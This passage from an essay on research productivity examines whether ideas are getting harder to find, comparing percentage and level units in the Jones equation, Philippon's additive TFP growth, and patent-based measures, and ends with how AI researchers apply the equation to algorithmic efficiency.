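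This makes the level unit harder to defend than the percentage unit. Whether β is above or below 1 depends on k, so the productivity of the same research can rise when output is the absolute gain in one measure and fall when it is the absolute gain in another. US research productivity falls in the level unit because β is 3.4 for TFP. If we measured progress by the fourth power of TFP, β would be 0.85 and research productivity would rise. Nobody would choose that measure without a special reason, but the equation allows it.

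The sign of β doesn't depend on k. If percentage gains in density are getting harder, so are percentage gains in its square root, its square or any other positive power. Researchers who use the percentage unit can therefore tell whether progress is getting harder without deciding which power of A is right, but they must decide before comparing values of β or r across fields.

The unit of constant difficulty also stays the same when the scale changes. With B as the measure, it is B raised to the power β/k, which equals A^β. Two analysts who start from different powers of A will report different difficulty exponents but agree, apart from a constant factor, on how many ideas of constant difficulty researchers found.

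Logarithms are another matter. If B = ln A, the absolute increase in B is the growth rate of A, so

(1/B) × dB/dt = θ × e^(−βB) × I^λ / B

If β is 0, the exponent for B is 1. Otherwise no fixed exponent fits this equation, and the apparent exponent, 1 + βB, keeps rising as progress continues. For chips, with density set to 1 at the start, the apparent exponent is about 2.4 after density has risen a thousand-fold and about 3.8 after a million-fold. The apparent exponent also depends on the starting point, because changing the units of A adds a constant to its logarithm. A researcher who fitted the Jones equation to such a score would find returns falling sharply, even if r for the original measure had never changed. This matters for AI because some capability scores behave more like logarithms of efficiency than like powers of it.

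### Why should exponential growth be the benchmark?

Before questioning the benchmark, DeLong had raised a more detailed objection. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, noted that about 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips some 32 million times as dense. Bloom and colleagues had estimated in an early draft of their paper that a doubling now took 25 times as many researchers. DeLong found it odd that anyone would be surprised, since the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first for only 25 times the effort.

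The comparison shows that "harder" is a strange description of what happened to chip research, but it does not make the level unit a better default. In that unit, the latest doubling contains as many ideas as all earlier doublings combined, and a chip researcher in 2014 finds 64,000 ideas for each one that a researcher found in 1971, which isn't what most people mean by an idea either. DeLong did not propose the level unit. He argued only that exponential growth should not be the automatic choice just because it is easy to write down.

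Economists adopted equal percentage improvements as the unit partly for convenience. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of this debate, quotes Romer's admission in his 1990 paper that unbounded exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Romer chose the equation partly because it was easy to work with, and left open whether research opportunities were running out. Many later models kept the assumption, and Bloom and colleagues used percentages to test it.

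Guzey and colleagues use an invented example to separate this test from the everyday question. Suppose the number of wheat researchers stays the same for 40 years, while yields start at 100 bushels per acre and their annual growth slows gradually from 3% to 2%. The constant number of researchers has not sustained constant exponential growth, and research productivity measured by percentage growth has fallen by a third. But because yields are now much higher, the annual gain has risen from 3 bushels to 5.4, so research productivity measured in bushels has risen by 80%. These numbers correspond to a β of about 0.4, which is inside the range where the two units disagree.

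They accept that the form an idea takes is irrelevant to the question about exponential growth, but they object to moving from that question to claims about ideas. They cite a magazine article in which Bloom and colleagues told managers that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find", without explaining the technical meaning of "idea".

Bloom and colleagues replied in a note that Guzey and colleagues published with the essay. They wrote that "there is no natural unit for ideas", which is why they focus on exponential growth. They also asked whether anyone really believed that the same effective number of researchers was working on Moore's Law in 1975 and 2005. They argued that linear growth in some industries would only strengthen their case, since sustaining exponential growth there would take even more effort.

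This defends the claim about exponential growth well, but not the magazine article's claim about ideas. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their tone suggests. Clancy's review found considerable consensus that constant proportional progress has required increasing research effort, and that the dispute centred on whether proportional progress is the right thing to measure.

In the published version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues defend their result against the possibility that they mismeasured output. Research effort in their cases doubles every 10 to 15 years or faster. For research productivity to be constant, a better measure of output would need growth rates that also double every 10 to 15 years, and nothing in the record shows that pattern. This is a good answer to the worry about mismeasured growth rates, since a constant error of one percentage point would not produce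 such a pattern. But the argument fails for chips if output is counted in the level unit, where equal absolute gains are equal numbers of ideas. The annual absolute gain then has to double every 10 to 15 years, and the gain in chip density doubled every two. The argument still works for the US economy in this unit, because the annual absolute gain in TFP rose by only about two-thirds in seven decades.

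### Did Bloom and colleagues choose units that suited their conclusion?

Guzey and colleagues also object that the paper changes its unit from one case to another. It uses percentages for chips, crops and TFP, but years of life saved for cancer and heart disease. They argue that if economists choose the unit in which past progress looks steady, measured output will be roughly constant whatever the actual pace of progress, so measured research productivity will fall whenever research effort rises.

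The logic is sound, and it describes the chip and medical cases fairly well, but not crops. Crop yields rose by roughly constant amounts, as Guzey and colleagues point out, but Bloom and colleagues still measured their growth in percentages. Their paper is therefore inconsistent, which weakens its claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", because the claim combines two different definitions of an idea.

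The inconsistency did not create the results, however, because using the level unit for medicine worked against the paper's conclusion. When A is rising, the trend in research productivity is always more favourable in the level unit than in the percentage unit. Bloom and colleagues describe counting new drug approvals, rather than the percentage change, as the conservative choice. Even by that measure, research productivity for drugs fell 5-fold between 1970 and 2014, while research effort rose 9-fold.

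The choice of unit hardly matters for life expectancy, which was about 72 years in 1973 and, at 1.8 years per decade, would reach about 77 three decades later. Switching to percentages would change the trend in research productivity by only about 7%, compared with falls of up to 25-fold in the paper's medical cases. For crops, every β above zero is also above 1, so research productivity still falls in those cases when measured in the level unit. Moore's Law is the main result that does depend on the unit, and it is also the example that Bloom and colleagues put in their abstract.

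### Other reasons why progress might take more effort

Someone who accepts the percentage unit could still doubt that β measures anything about ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a blog essay, compares the economy to a car. In Romer's version, a steady supply of fuel raises the car's speed by 1% every hour. Mechanics then notice that the car is burning about 20 times as much fuel as before for the same percentage gain in speed. They conclude that the drive shaft becomes harder to accelerate the faster it spins, though the car might instead be going uphill, the road might have become rougher, or the engine might need repair.

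One of the essay's two points with this analogy is that the data do not identify β by itself. Suppose economists observe A^σ rather than A, because doubling the stock of ideas may less than double output if firms are slow to use them. This is the same change of scale as before, with σ in place of k. In steady growth, economists can then infer only σλ/β from the data, which is about 0.3 for the US economy. A β of 3.4 fits if σ and λ are both 1, but a β of about 1 fits equally well if σ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6.

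This is a serious problem for estimating how steeply difficulty rises, but less of one for the claim that it rises at all. As long as σ and λ are positive and θ is constant, rising effort cannot produce steady growth when β is zero.

More damagingly, θ may not be constant. If something outside the search for ideas made researchers less effective every year, θ would fall, and research productivity in the percentage unit could keep falling even if β were zero. Clancy mentions possible causes such as an ageing scientific workforce, firms' retreat from basic science and the growing importance of citations in judging scientists. Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest that established firms may have moved towards "defensive" research that protects their market position.

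The two explanations differ on what would happen if research paused for ten years. If β is positive and θ is constant, the next discovery would be just as hard as before, because difficulty depends on A, which wouldn't change during the pause. If θ is falling because of ageing or institutions, the next discovery would be harder, although reforms might reverse the decline. Long-run trends can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because A has risen steadily over time.

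Bloom and colleagues may also have overestimated the rise in effort. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could wipe out the 18-fold rise for chips:

1. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to 8-fold, a figure that Bloom and colleagues report themselves.
2. If half of that research now goes into products such as sensors and solar cells, the rise is 4-fold.
3. If talented people have left for software, so that a typical chip researcher is at the 99.25th percentile of ability instead of the 99.75th and produces a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise at all.
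4. If older and more bureaucratic firms make researchers half as effective, the amount of effective research has halved.

Guzey and colleagues do not believe this is what happened, and present it to show that the estimate is fragile. The third step is the most important and the most disputed. Bloom and colleagues rely on their wage adjustment to correct for talent, but Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies much less than ability. In 1956, William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, was the highest-paid researcher at his laboratory, and he earned only five times as much as the lowest-paid. The fourth step differs from the others because, if bureaucracy makes the same people less effective, research productivity really has fallen, although not because ideas are harder to find.

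For the whole economy, the output measure is also a problem, because TFP moves with recessions and other events unrelated to research. Guzey and colleagues calculate from the paper's own data that US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Changing the unit does not fix this, because a fall in TFP counts as negative research output in both the percentage unit and the level unit.

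## Does measured productivity grow by constant percentages or by constant amounts?

Economists have long puzzled over why the percentage growth of US TFP fell while research effort kept rising. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that there was no slowdown because TFP grows by constant amounts. If TFP rises by the same amount every year, its percentage growth falls as its level rises.

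### The straight line in US data

Philippon uses two series for US TFP after the Second World War. One comes from the economist John Fernald and covers private business. The other, by Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, covers the whole economy and also has data for 22 other countries, going back to 1890.

TFP, set to 1 in 1947, rises by about 0.0245 a year in the whole-economy series and by 0.0276 in Fernald's. An increase of 0.0245 was growth of nearly 2.5% in 1947, about 1.2% once TFP had doubled some 40 years later, and 1% after 60 years.

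Philippon fits a straight line and an exponential curve to total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983 and extends both to 2019. Actual TFP stays close to the line, while the exponential curve overshoots by a growing margin.

If TFP grows linearly, output per hour rises by a larger amount each year, because a more productive economy also accumulates more buildings and machines. Its percentage growth still falls towards zero. On Philippon's estimates, US output in 2060 would be 59% higher than in 2020 if TFP growth is linear and about 100% higher if it is exponential, with population held constant.

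### How far apart are the two paths?

Suppose TFP was 1 twenty years ago and is 1.5 today. A straight line through these points rises by 0.025 a year, and an exponential curve through them grows by about 2.05% a year.

| Years from the start | Constant amounts | Constant percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 2.50 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 7.59 |

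During the first twenty years, the constant-percentage and constant-amount paths never differ by more than about 2%. Annual US TFP growth has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and ten years of shocks that size typically push TFP almost 4% away from its trend. Twenty years of data therefore can't distinguish the two paths. After a hundred years, the constant-percentage path is more than twice as high as the constant-amount path.

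Philippon's 2023 revision of *Additive Growth* roughly estimates how long it would take to distinguish constant-percentage growth from constant-amount growth. If growth starts at a known rate of 2% and TFP is measured with an error of 1%, the two forecasts are two standard errors apart after about ten years. But this treats each year's error as temporary. If shocks of 1.2% a year permanently change the level of TFP, the same separation takes about 30 years, even if the initial trend is known exactly.

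When Robert Solow first calculated US TFP in 1957, the data ran only from 1909 to 1949, and growth had picked up around 1930. Philippon finds that these data barely change the odds between growth by constant percentages and growth by constant amounts, which may be why the exponential assumption went unchallenged for so long.

### Ten-year forecasts

Philippon's main test compares the errors of two simple forecasting rules over the next ten or twenty years. One rule projects that productivity will grow by a constant amount each year, and the other by a constant percentage. Both rules update their estimate of the trend every year, giving a weight of 5% to the latest change and 95% to the previous estimate, so the test doesn't require either the amount or the percentage to stay constant for a century.

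For the US between 1890 and 2019, the exponential rule's typical error is 24% larger than the additive rule's at ten years and 44% larger at twenty. Across the 23 countries since 1950, its ten-year error is 59% larger on average, and the additive rule does better in every country.

The international results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of these countries were catching up with the US for part of the period. A reader commenting on *Is growth linear not exponential*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, points out that growth normally slows as poorer countries catch up. This slowdown would favour a linear forecast however technology grows at the frontier. The annual increases also aren't constant everywhere. Measured against the US level of 1947, TFP in the euro area rose by 0.037 a year before 1991 and by only 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's annual increases fell by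 a similar proportion.

The US result could also be due to chance. To check, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with the same average and variability as in the postwar US. The additive rule did better in about a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow. This is good evidence against exponential growth at a constant rate. It is weaker evidence against growth whose percentage rate drifts down for some other reason, because the simulated histories contained no lasting changes in the trend.

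### The 2026 follow-up

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare the models more formally. (Callum Jones, the first author, is not the Jones of the Jones equation.) The trend can drift at random in both models, as an amount in one and as a percentage in the other. The comparison uses US data from 1890 to 2022, without the war years 1942 to 1946:

1. For each year, each model produces a probability distribution for TFP ten years later.
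2. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the TFP that actually occurred.
3. The difference between the two models' total scores is the log Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one over the other.
4. This factor updates an initial belief that gives the exponential model 90% and the additive model 10%.

The weight on the additive model stays near 10% until about the 1970s. It then climbs to nearly 100% and stays there, except for a short dip in the 2000s. The additive model's typical ten-year error is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on an index that starts at 1 in 1890.

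Jones and colleagues count the evidence at a quarter of its nominal strength. A score difference of 3 would normally mean odds of about 20 to 1, but they warn that noisy data can easily produce a difference of that size by chance. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years also share nine of their ten years, so they are not independent evidence.

The additive model also has smaller forecast errors than the exponential model in 22 of the 23 countries, and in the median country its errors are 56% as large. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of errors the exception is Greece. The data for Korea and Taiwan also support the additive model, while the evidence for China is ambiguous because growth there took off around 1980.

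They also convert productivity forecasts by professional economists and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers into forecasts of TFP. These mostly fit the additive model, except for the council's optimistic forecasts of 2017 to 2021. But a forecaster who believes in exponential growth and lowers the rate after each disappointing decade would produce similar forecasts, so the fit is weak evidence about which process generates TFP.

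### Does the additive model win because of its trend or its noise?

*Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 blog post, made the most specific criticism of Philippon's first version. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. For US TFP since 1954, the post finds a ratio of about 50 in favour of linear over exponential growth. When both models allow the random shocks to shrink over time, the ratio falls to 1.56. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would then give linear growth a probability of 61%.

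The ratio falls because US growth has become much steadier. The standard deviation of annual TFP growth was 4.9% before the Second World War and 1.5% afterwards, while the standard deviation of the absolute changes hardly moved. A linear model with shocks of constant size predicts this steadier growth, because each shock becomes a smaller percentage of TFP as TFP rises, whereas an exponential model with constant percentage shocks does not. Philippon reasonably counts this as an advantage of the linear model, but it is evidence about the fluctuations around the trend and doesn't show whether the trend itself is linear.

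The 2026 paper deals with this objection by letting the size of the shocks change up to three times in both models. The additive model's weight still ends near 100%. It also ends near 100% when both trends can jump twice, and when the exponential trend can jump more often than the additive one.

These results are compatible with the blog post's. The post scores forecasts one year ahead, and a line and an exponential curve are almost the same over one year, whereas Jones and colleagues score forecasts ten years ahead. Philippon's 2023 tests likewise decisively favoured the additive model at every horizon except one year.

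The evidence is therefore fairly strong that forecasts made by projecting US growth rates forward for a decade or more have been too high. The evidence that TFP follows an exactly straight line is much weaker. Jones and colleagues concede that they could not reject models in which TFP curves upward less than an exponential. In the abstract of the NBER working-paper version, they call US growth "conditionally additive", meaning that the expected next increase, given what has happened so far, does not grow in proportion to TFP.

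### Rare jumps and the very long run

Philippon divides history into periods, each with its own constant increment, because a single straight line can't describe several centuries. Extended backwards, the postwar US line would reach zero TFP around 1906. The series uses US data from 1930 onwards and British data before that, for which Philippon approximates TFP by raising income per person to the power of two-thirds.

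| Period | TFP at the start (1930 = 1) | Yearly increase | Average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.3 | 0.00105 | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.7% |
| 1930–2020 | 1 | 0.0418 | 1.7% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) grows linearly within each period, but its average percentage growth rate more than doubles from one period to the next. Over the whole 370 years, TFP grew faster than exponentially.

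Philippon attributes the later jumps to general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electric power that change most of the economy. The earliest jump is harder to interpret because the British data don't include hours worked, and people may have started working more. The ninefold jump in 1930 partly reflects the switch from British to American data. In US data alone, the break comes around 1933, and the yearly increase rises a little over threefold.

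Philippon cites Alexander Field's research, which describes 1929 to 1941 as the most technologically progressive years in US history. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer built new estimates with better data on workers' skills and rejected the claim that the 1930s had the century's fastest TFP growth. Their finding weakens the historical explanation for the break, though they did not test whether the yearly increments changed.

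Breaks also make the linear model more flexible. *Report likelihood ratios* counts 11 adjustable parameters in Philippon's long-run model (three dates, four slopes and four levels of volatility), against two in a plain exponential model. When the post gives the exponential model the same number of breaks, the long British series favours it over the linear model by a factor of 3,742. The post's author distrusts the exact figure because the software struggled to find the best fit. A reader, in another comment on the Roots of Progress essay, simulated 133 years of exponential growth with realistic noise and found that a line with one bend consistently fitted better than an exponential curve. A good fit from a bent line is therefore weak evidence that growth is linear.

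The essay accepts the linear pattern for recent decades but objects that the model does not explain how often breaks occur or how large they are. Philippon does sketch a process in which each year has a small chance, between 0.5% and 1%, of bringing a new general-purpose technology that resets the yearly increment to some fraction of current TFP. At the three historical breaks, these fractions were about 0.35%, 0.94% and 4.4%.

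In this sketch, the size of a technological revolution is a percentage of existing productivity, so exponential growth returns in the long run. If breaks arrive once a century on average and the new increment averages 1.9% of TFP (the mean of the three historical values), expected TFP eventually grows by about 1% a year. Someone could therefore accept Philippon's evidence and still use percentages to compare technological eras.

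### Which measure of productivity is linear?

Even within one era, productivity that grows by constant amounts in one measure may not do so in another. Economists can treat technology as multiplying the output of labour and capital together, which gives ordinary TFP, or as multiplying the output of labour alone. When capital receives 30% of income, the labour version is TFP raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If ordinary TFP triples by constant yearly amounts, the labour version rises 4.8-fold, and its yearly increases are 60% larger at the end than at the start.

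Philippon tries both versions on Fernald's US data, with and without the contribution of better education. None of the four series shows a statistically significant trend in its yearly increments. Since one version is a power of the other, they can't both be linear, so 72 years of data are too few to show which one is linear. Philippon prefers ordinary TFP with education included, partly because it matches the data available for other countries.

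### Why linear productivity does not make research productivity constant

If research effort had not changed, constant absolute gains in TFP would mean that research is as productive as ever and that economists were using the wrong unit. In the Jones equation, constant effort and constant absolute gains imply a β of 1, which is how Philippon reads the data.

But US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If β were 1, the yearly increments should have grown just as much, or about tenfold if λ is 0.75. They stayed roughly flat, so research productivity fell even in the level unit. With effort growing by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.5%, flat increments imply an average β of about 3.9 (1 plus 4.3/1.5). Bloom and colleagues estimated somewhat lower values of β: 3.4 in their 2017 working paper and 3.1 in the version published in 2020.

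Philippon accepts that additive growth leaves unexplained why so many more researchers did not produce faster growth, because that puzzle concerns the idea production function rather than the path of TFP. It arises whether TFP grows by constant percentages or by constant amounts.

One solution Philippon mentions is to make TFP the logarithm of accumulated knowledge. If each researcher adds the same amount to knowledge and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, knowledge eventually grows by 4% a year and its logarithm rises by 0.04 a year. Kortum's search model gives the same result when the distribution of techniques has an exponential tail. This explains why TFP grows in a straight line, but only because each addition to knowledge raises TFP by less than the one before.

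Alternatively, a growing research workforce may spread across a growing number of products, as in a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, so that effort per product stays the same. Research on each product could then be as productive as before. However, research effort also rose steeply within single fields such as computer chips.

The value of β also determines how long the benefits of a discovery last. Philippon asks what would have happened if the productivity surge of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. With exponential growth at a rate that doesn't depend on TFP, TFP today would be 58% higher, which Philippon finds wildly implausible. With additive growth, it would be 10% higher. If β is between 3 and 4, even the absolute gain would have shrunk to almost nothing by today, because the economy would have used up its easier improvements sooner.

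## What changes if ideas are counted as patents?

The percentage unit and the level unit both measure ideas by their effect on productivity. Counting patents is more direct. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, and patent offices are supposed to grant one only if the invention is new and useful. If each patent counts as one idea, research productivity is the number of patents per researcher or per dollar of research spending.

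### From flat patenting to a surge

For most of the twentieth century, patent counts behaved much like counts of ideas measured as equal percentage improvements. Kortum reports that US research employment rose sixfold in the four decades before 1997, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. He also reports no trend between 1952 and 1990 in the patents that France, Germany, the UK and the US granted to their own residents, though Japan's rose. Within US manufacturing, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell in every industry with data, so the overall fall did not come only from research moving into industries that patent little.

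When the number of patents per year is flat and TFP grows by a steady percentage, the average patent raises TFP by a constant percentage. This is why Bloom and colleagues cite the patent record of "most of the 20th century" in support of their unit. But if TFP rose by constant amounts, as Philippon argues, the same flat patent count would imply that the average patent added a constant amount.

Patenting then increased sharply. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Table of Annual U.S. Patent Activity Since 1790* lists 68,405 patents for inventions in 1966. The number was 111,984 in 1997, according to the National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents*, and 356,640 in 2020, according to the patent-law blog Patently-O (2021). Part of the rise came from foreign inventors, whose patents Kortum had left out because US research did not produce their inventions. But patents to US residents also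 rose, from about 54,000 in 1966 to 85,068 in 2000, the first year covered by FRED's *U.S. Granted Utility Patents Originating in All U.S. States, Territories, and Regions*.

If each patent still raised productivity by the same percentage, the threefold rise in patents after 1997 should have roughly tripled TFP growth, but it didn't. Patents don't track absolute gains in productivity either. They rose about fivefold between 1966 and 2020, while the yearly gain in TFP stayed the same in Philippon's linear model. The average patent in 2020 therefore corresponded to about a fifth of the absolute gain in TFP that a patent did in 1966, and about a tenth of the percentage gain. This comparison is crude because inventions take years to affect productivity, but a lag of a few years can't explain a gap that large. Either the typical invention has become much less important to the economy, or a patent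 no longer represents the same amount of invention.

### Why a patent is an uneven unit

Griliches (1989) warned that patents are not a constant measure of invention, partly because the number granted depends on a government agency's budget. In 1979, for example, grants fell sharply because the US Patent Office lacked the money to print patents it had already approved. Economists can avoid this problem by counting patents by application date instead of grant date.

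Changes in the law are harder to correct for. Erdil and colleagues point out that they can change the number of patents without any change in research. Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, used US and international data to test the common explanation that the US surge came from a specialised patent appeals court Congress created in 1982. They found little support for it and concluded that innovation really had increased, because firms managed research better. Their study came before the threefold rise since 1997, so it can't show what caused that rise.

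Firms protect many inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them, and the share they patent may also change over time. In an earlier study, Kortum had concluded that a falling share must explain some of the decline in patents per researcher. The 1994 model instead assumes a constant share, and surveys of research managers give that assumption some support.

Patents also differ enormously in importance. Economists often judge a patent by how many later patents cite it, but Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, give examples of how misleading this can be. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had received ten citations by 2018. A five-year-old's 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing had received eleven, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins. Patent examiners had added many of these citations.

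### Weighting patents by importance

Weighting patents by citations makes the measured long-run trend in invention much steeper. The US Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, so an index based on citations in a patent's first ten years shows almost no innovation before the 1940s. Counting all later citations brings the earlier period above zero, but Kelly and colleagues find that the years after 1980 still score far higher than the age of electricity and the telephone. They regard this gap mostly as a flaw in the measure.

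Their alternative uses the text of the patents, which is available back to 1840:

1. They convert each patent into a list of word frequencies, with extra weight on words that were rare in earlier patents. "Alternating current" counts for a lot in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent because few earlier patents had used the phrase.
2. They score the similarity of two patents from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
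3. A patent's importance is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years, divided by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. A high score means that the patent was unlike what came before and like what came after.
4. They subtract the average score for each year and call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs.

By the text measure, US invention per head came in three waves, in the 1870s, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. The raw number of patents per head was flat from 1870 to 1930, dipped until 1980 and then rose sharply, so it shows only the last wave.

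Kelly and colleagues checked their text-based scores against about 250 historically important patents. On average, these patents rank at the 74th percentile by text score and the 54th by citations. Adjusting both measures for year nearly closes the gap, with averages at the 78th and 75th percentiles. The text method ranks some important patents far too low, including Morse code, which it puts in the bottom fifth.

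The main weakness for studying the trend is the fourth step, which subtracts each year's average. This removes changes in language that affect all patents, as intended, but it would also remove a general decline in quality. If every patent in 2000 were half as important as its counterpart in 1980, the average for 2000 would also be lower, and subtracting it would cancel out the decline. The number of breakthroughs could then stay the same or even rise along with the total number of patents. The measure is therefore better at showing which patents stand out from others of their time than whether the typical patent has become a smaller idea.

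### More patents per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge Bloom and colleagues most directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched US patents to confidential Census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, so they could study how much research it takes to produce a patent separately from how much growth follows from one.

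Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, real research spending rose 2.9-fold, and patents per real research dollar rose about 1.5-fold. Citations per dollar also rose. Breakthroughs per dollar surged, fell back, and ended above where they started. Much of the earlier research relied on publicly traded firms. Their patents per dollar ended slightly below the starting level, but their share of US patents had fallen from 63% to 55%.

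Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide it by skilled wages. This difference doesn't explain their disagreement, because skilled wages have risen faster than prices. Dividing by wages would make research effort grow more slowly, so patents per unit of effort would rise even more.

The starting date matters more, because the data begin near the bottom of the long dip in patents per head, and Kortum's figures show patents per researcher falling for decades before that. Over the whole postwar period, research productivity measured in patents fell and then rose, which is odd if the only change is in how hard ideas are to find. It looks more like a change in what firms patent, who does the research, or which fields are new. The type of firm certainly changed. Manufacturers held more than 70% of patents in the 1970s and about 30% by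 the 2010s.

Fort and colleagues also compare each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research by 10% went on to produce about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016 the figure was almost 5%. They don't claim that the extra research caused all of the extra patents, but they argue that bias could explain the rise between the two periods only if the bias grew over time.

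Finally, they test whether the average firm produces fewer patents over time for a given amount of research. They find a statistically significant decline in only 2 of 18 versions. One of those two is the most obvious version, which compares the number of patents with research spending, so the overall result is weaker evidence against a decline than it seems.

However, the trend in this test's results depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, which affects evidence on both sides. The test's baseline for each period is the expected number of patents from a firm with one unit of research. The response to research changes over time here, so a different unit gives a different trend. Unless the research variable is first centred on some typical value, switching from thousands to millions of dollars would multiply the ratio of the final baseline to the first by about 4.6, without changing any prediction.

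### Less growth per patent

If patents became easier to produce and growth did not speed up, growth per patent must have fallen. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that markets are to blame. New technologies help the economy only if people adopt them, so a better seed, in the essay's example, doesn't help if farmers don't buy it. The essay cites research finding that firms' own productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share. It also cites research that points to lagging firms' failure to catch up with leaders.

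Some of the essay's evidence has since weakened. It reported three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, based on an April 2025 draft by Fort and colleagues. The 2026 version of that paper describes a rise followed by a partial fall. The essay also cites the decline in the average patent's stock market value as a sign that markets reward good technology less. But we would also expect that decline if the average patent contained less of an invention.

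The market explanation fits the whole economy better than it fits individual technologies. Firms with poor products may hold down US productivity by keeping their customers, but they can't lower the density of the most advanced computer chip, and research effort per doubling of chip density still rose steeply.

Fort and colleagues have a better argument that patents haven't simply become trivial. If they had, firms that patent more should benefit less than they used to. In 1977–1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points faster growth in sales per worker. In 2012–2017, such a firm had 3.7 points faster growth. The decline was in the part of growth that firms share regardless of their own patents, possibly because ideas now spread less from one firm to another.

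But this result is for percentage increases in a firm's patent stock. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more for a 10% increase, and a firm with 1,000 needs 100. If a typical stock grew tenfold while the benefit of a 10% increase tripled, each patent would bring about a third as much growth as before. The firm-level result therefore shows that patenting still goes together with growth, but not that one patent brings as much growth as it used to. Growing firms may also patent more for other reasons, and they may take some of their sales from rivals.

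### The same research gives two different returns

Counting ideas as patents used to give the same answer as counting them by percentage growth. The table compares Kortum's figures for 1957–1989 with those of Fort and colleagues. Kortum measures research by the number of industrial scientists and engineers and productivity by TFP, while Fort and colleagues use real research spending and sales per worker.

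| | 1957–1989 | Late 1970s to mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | up about 3-fold | up 2.9-fold |
| Patents per year | roughly flat | up about 4.4-fold |
| Productivity growth rate | roughly steady | roughly flat |
| Research productivity, in patents | falls about 3-fold | rises 1.5-fold |
| Research productivity, in percentage growth | falls about 3-fold | falls 2.9-fold |

In the later period, patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold while growth per patent fell 4.4-fold, so growth per research dollar fell 2.9-fold. The 4.4 is the rise in research spending multiplied by the rise in patents per dollar.

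The same research series also gives very different values of r, the returns to research, depending on what A measures. Research spending grew by about 3% a year in the later period, and TFP grew by about 1.1% a year on Philippon's line, so r is roughly 0.4 when A is TFP.

If A is the total stock of patents, then in the level version of the Jones equation, with λ set to 1, patents per research dollar are proportional to A^(1−β). Patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold as the stock grew, so β must be below 1 and r above 1. The exact values depend on how much the stock grew. If it doubled, then 2^(1−β) = 1.5, so β is about 0.4 and r is about 2.4. If it tripled, r is about 1.6.

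When β is between 0 and 1, percentage gains in the stock of patents still become harder. Fort and colleagues recognise that more patents a year need not mean faster percentage growth in the stock, but they report that the aggregate stock's growth rate rose over the period, though with large swings.

The patent figure shows whether a research budget still buys as many patentable inventions, while the TFP figure shows whether it still buys as much economic growth. A government deciding how much research it needs to keep incomes growing wants the TFP figure. Someone who suspects that scientists are running out of discoveries would care more about the patent figure, if patents measured discoveries consistently.

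### Patents and AI research

The dispute affects what people expect from AI researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding a huge number of AI researchers could restore rapid growth. If the obstacle is instead putting inventions to use, extra researchers would help less.

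Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI itself. Researchers publish many improvements to algorithms without patenting them, and companies keep others secret. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the rise in software patents can make a patent look influential merely because many similar ones follow it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), instead measures output by the performance of 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021.

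A patent count also wouldn't measure how much compute a new method saves. That saving is what matters for AI speeding up its own development, whether or not anyone patents the method.

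## How is the percentage unit used to estimate returns to AI research?

Researchers who study AI progress have adopted the Jones equation almost unchanged, but they use A for algorithmic efficiency instead of TFP. Each halving of the compute needed for a given result doubles efficiency, so every halving counts as the same amount of research output.

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues applied the equation to several kinds of software for the research organisation Epoch AI. An appendix to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the assumption about units explicit: "each idea will improve software by some proportional amount", so a constant stream of ideas produces exponential growth.

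The percentage unit suits software, where a new method often cuts the compute needed by some fraction, such as half. Forethought, a research group, also offers less direct support for the unit. In many industries, the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That pattern has the same mathematical form, but its input is production instead of research, and it doesn't show how large a single idea is.
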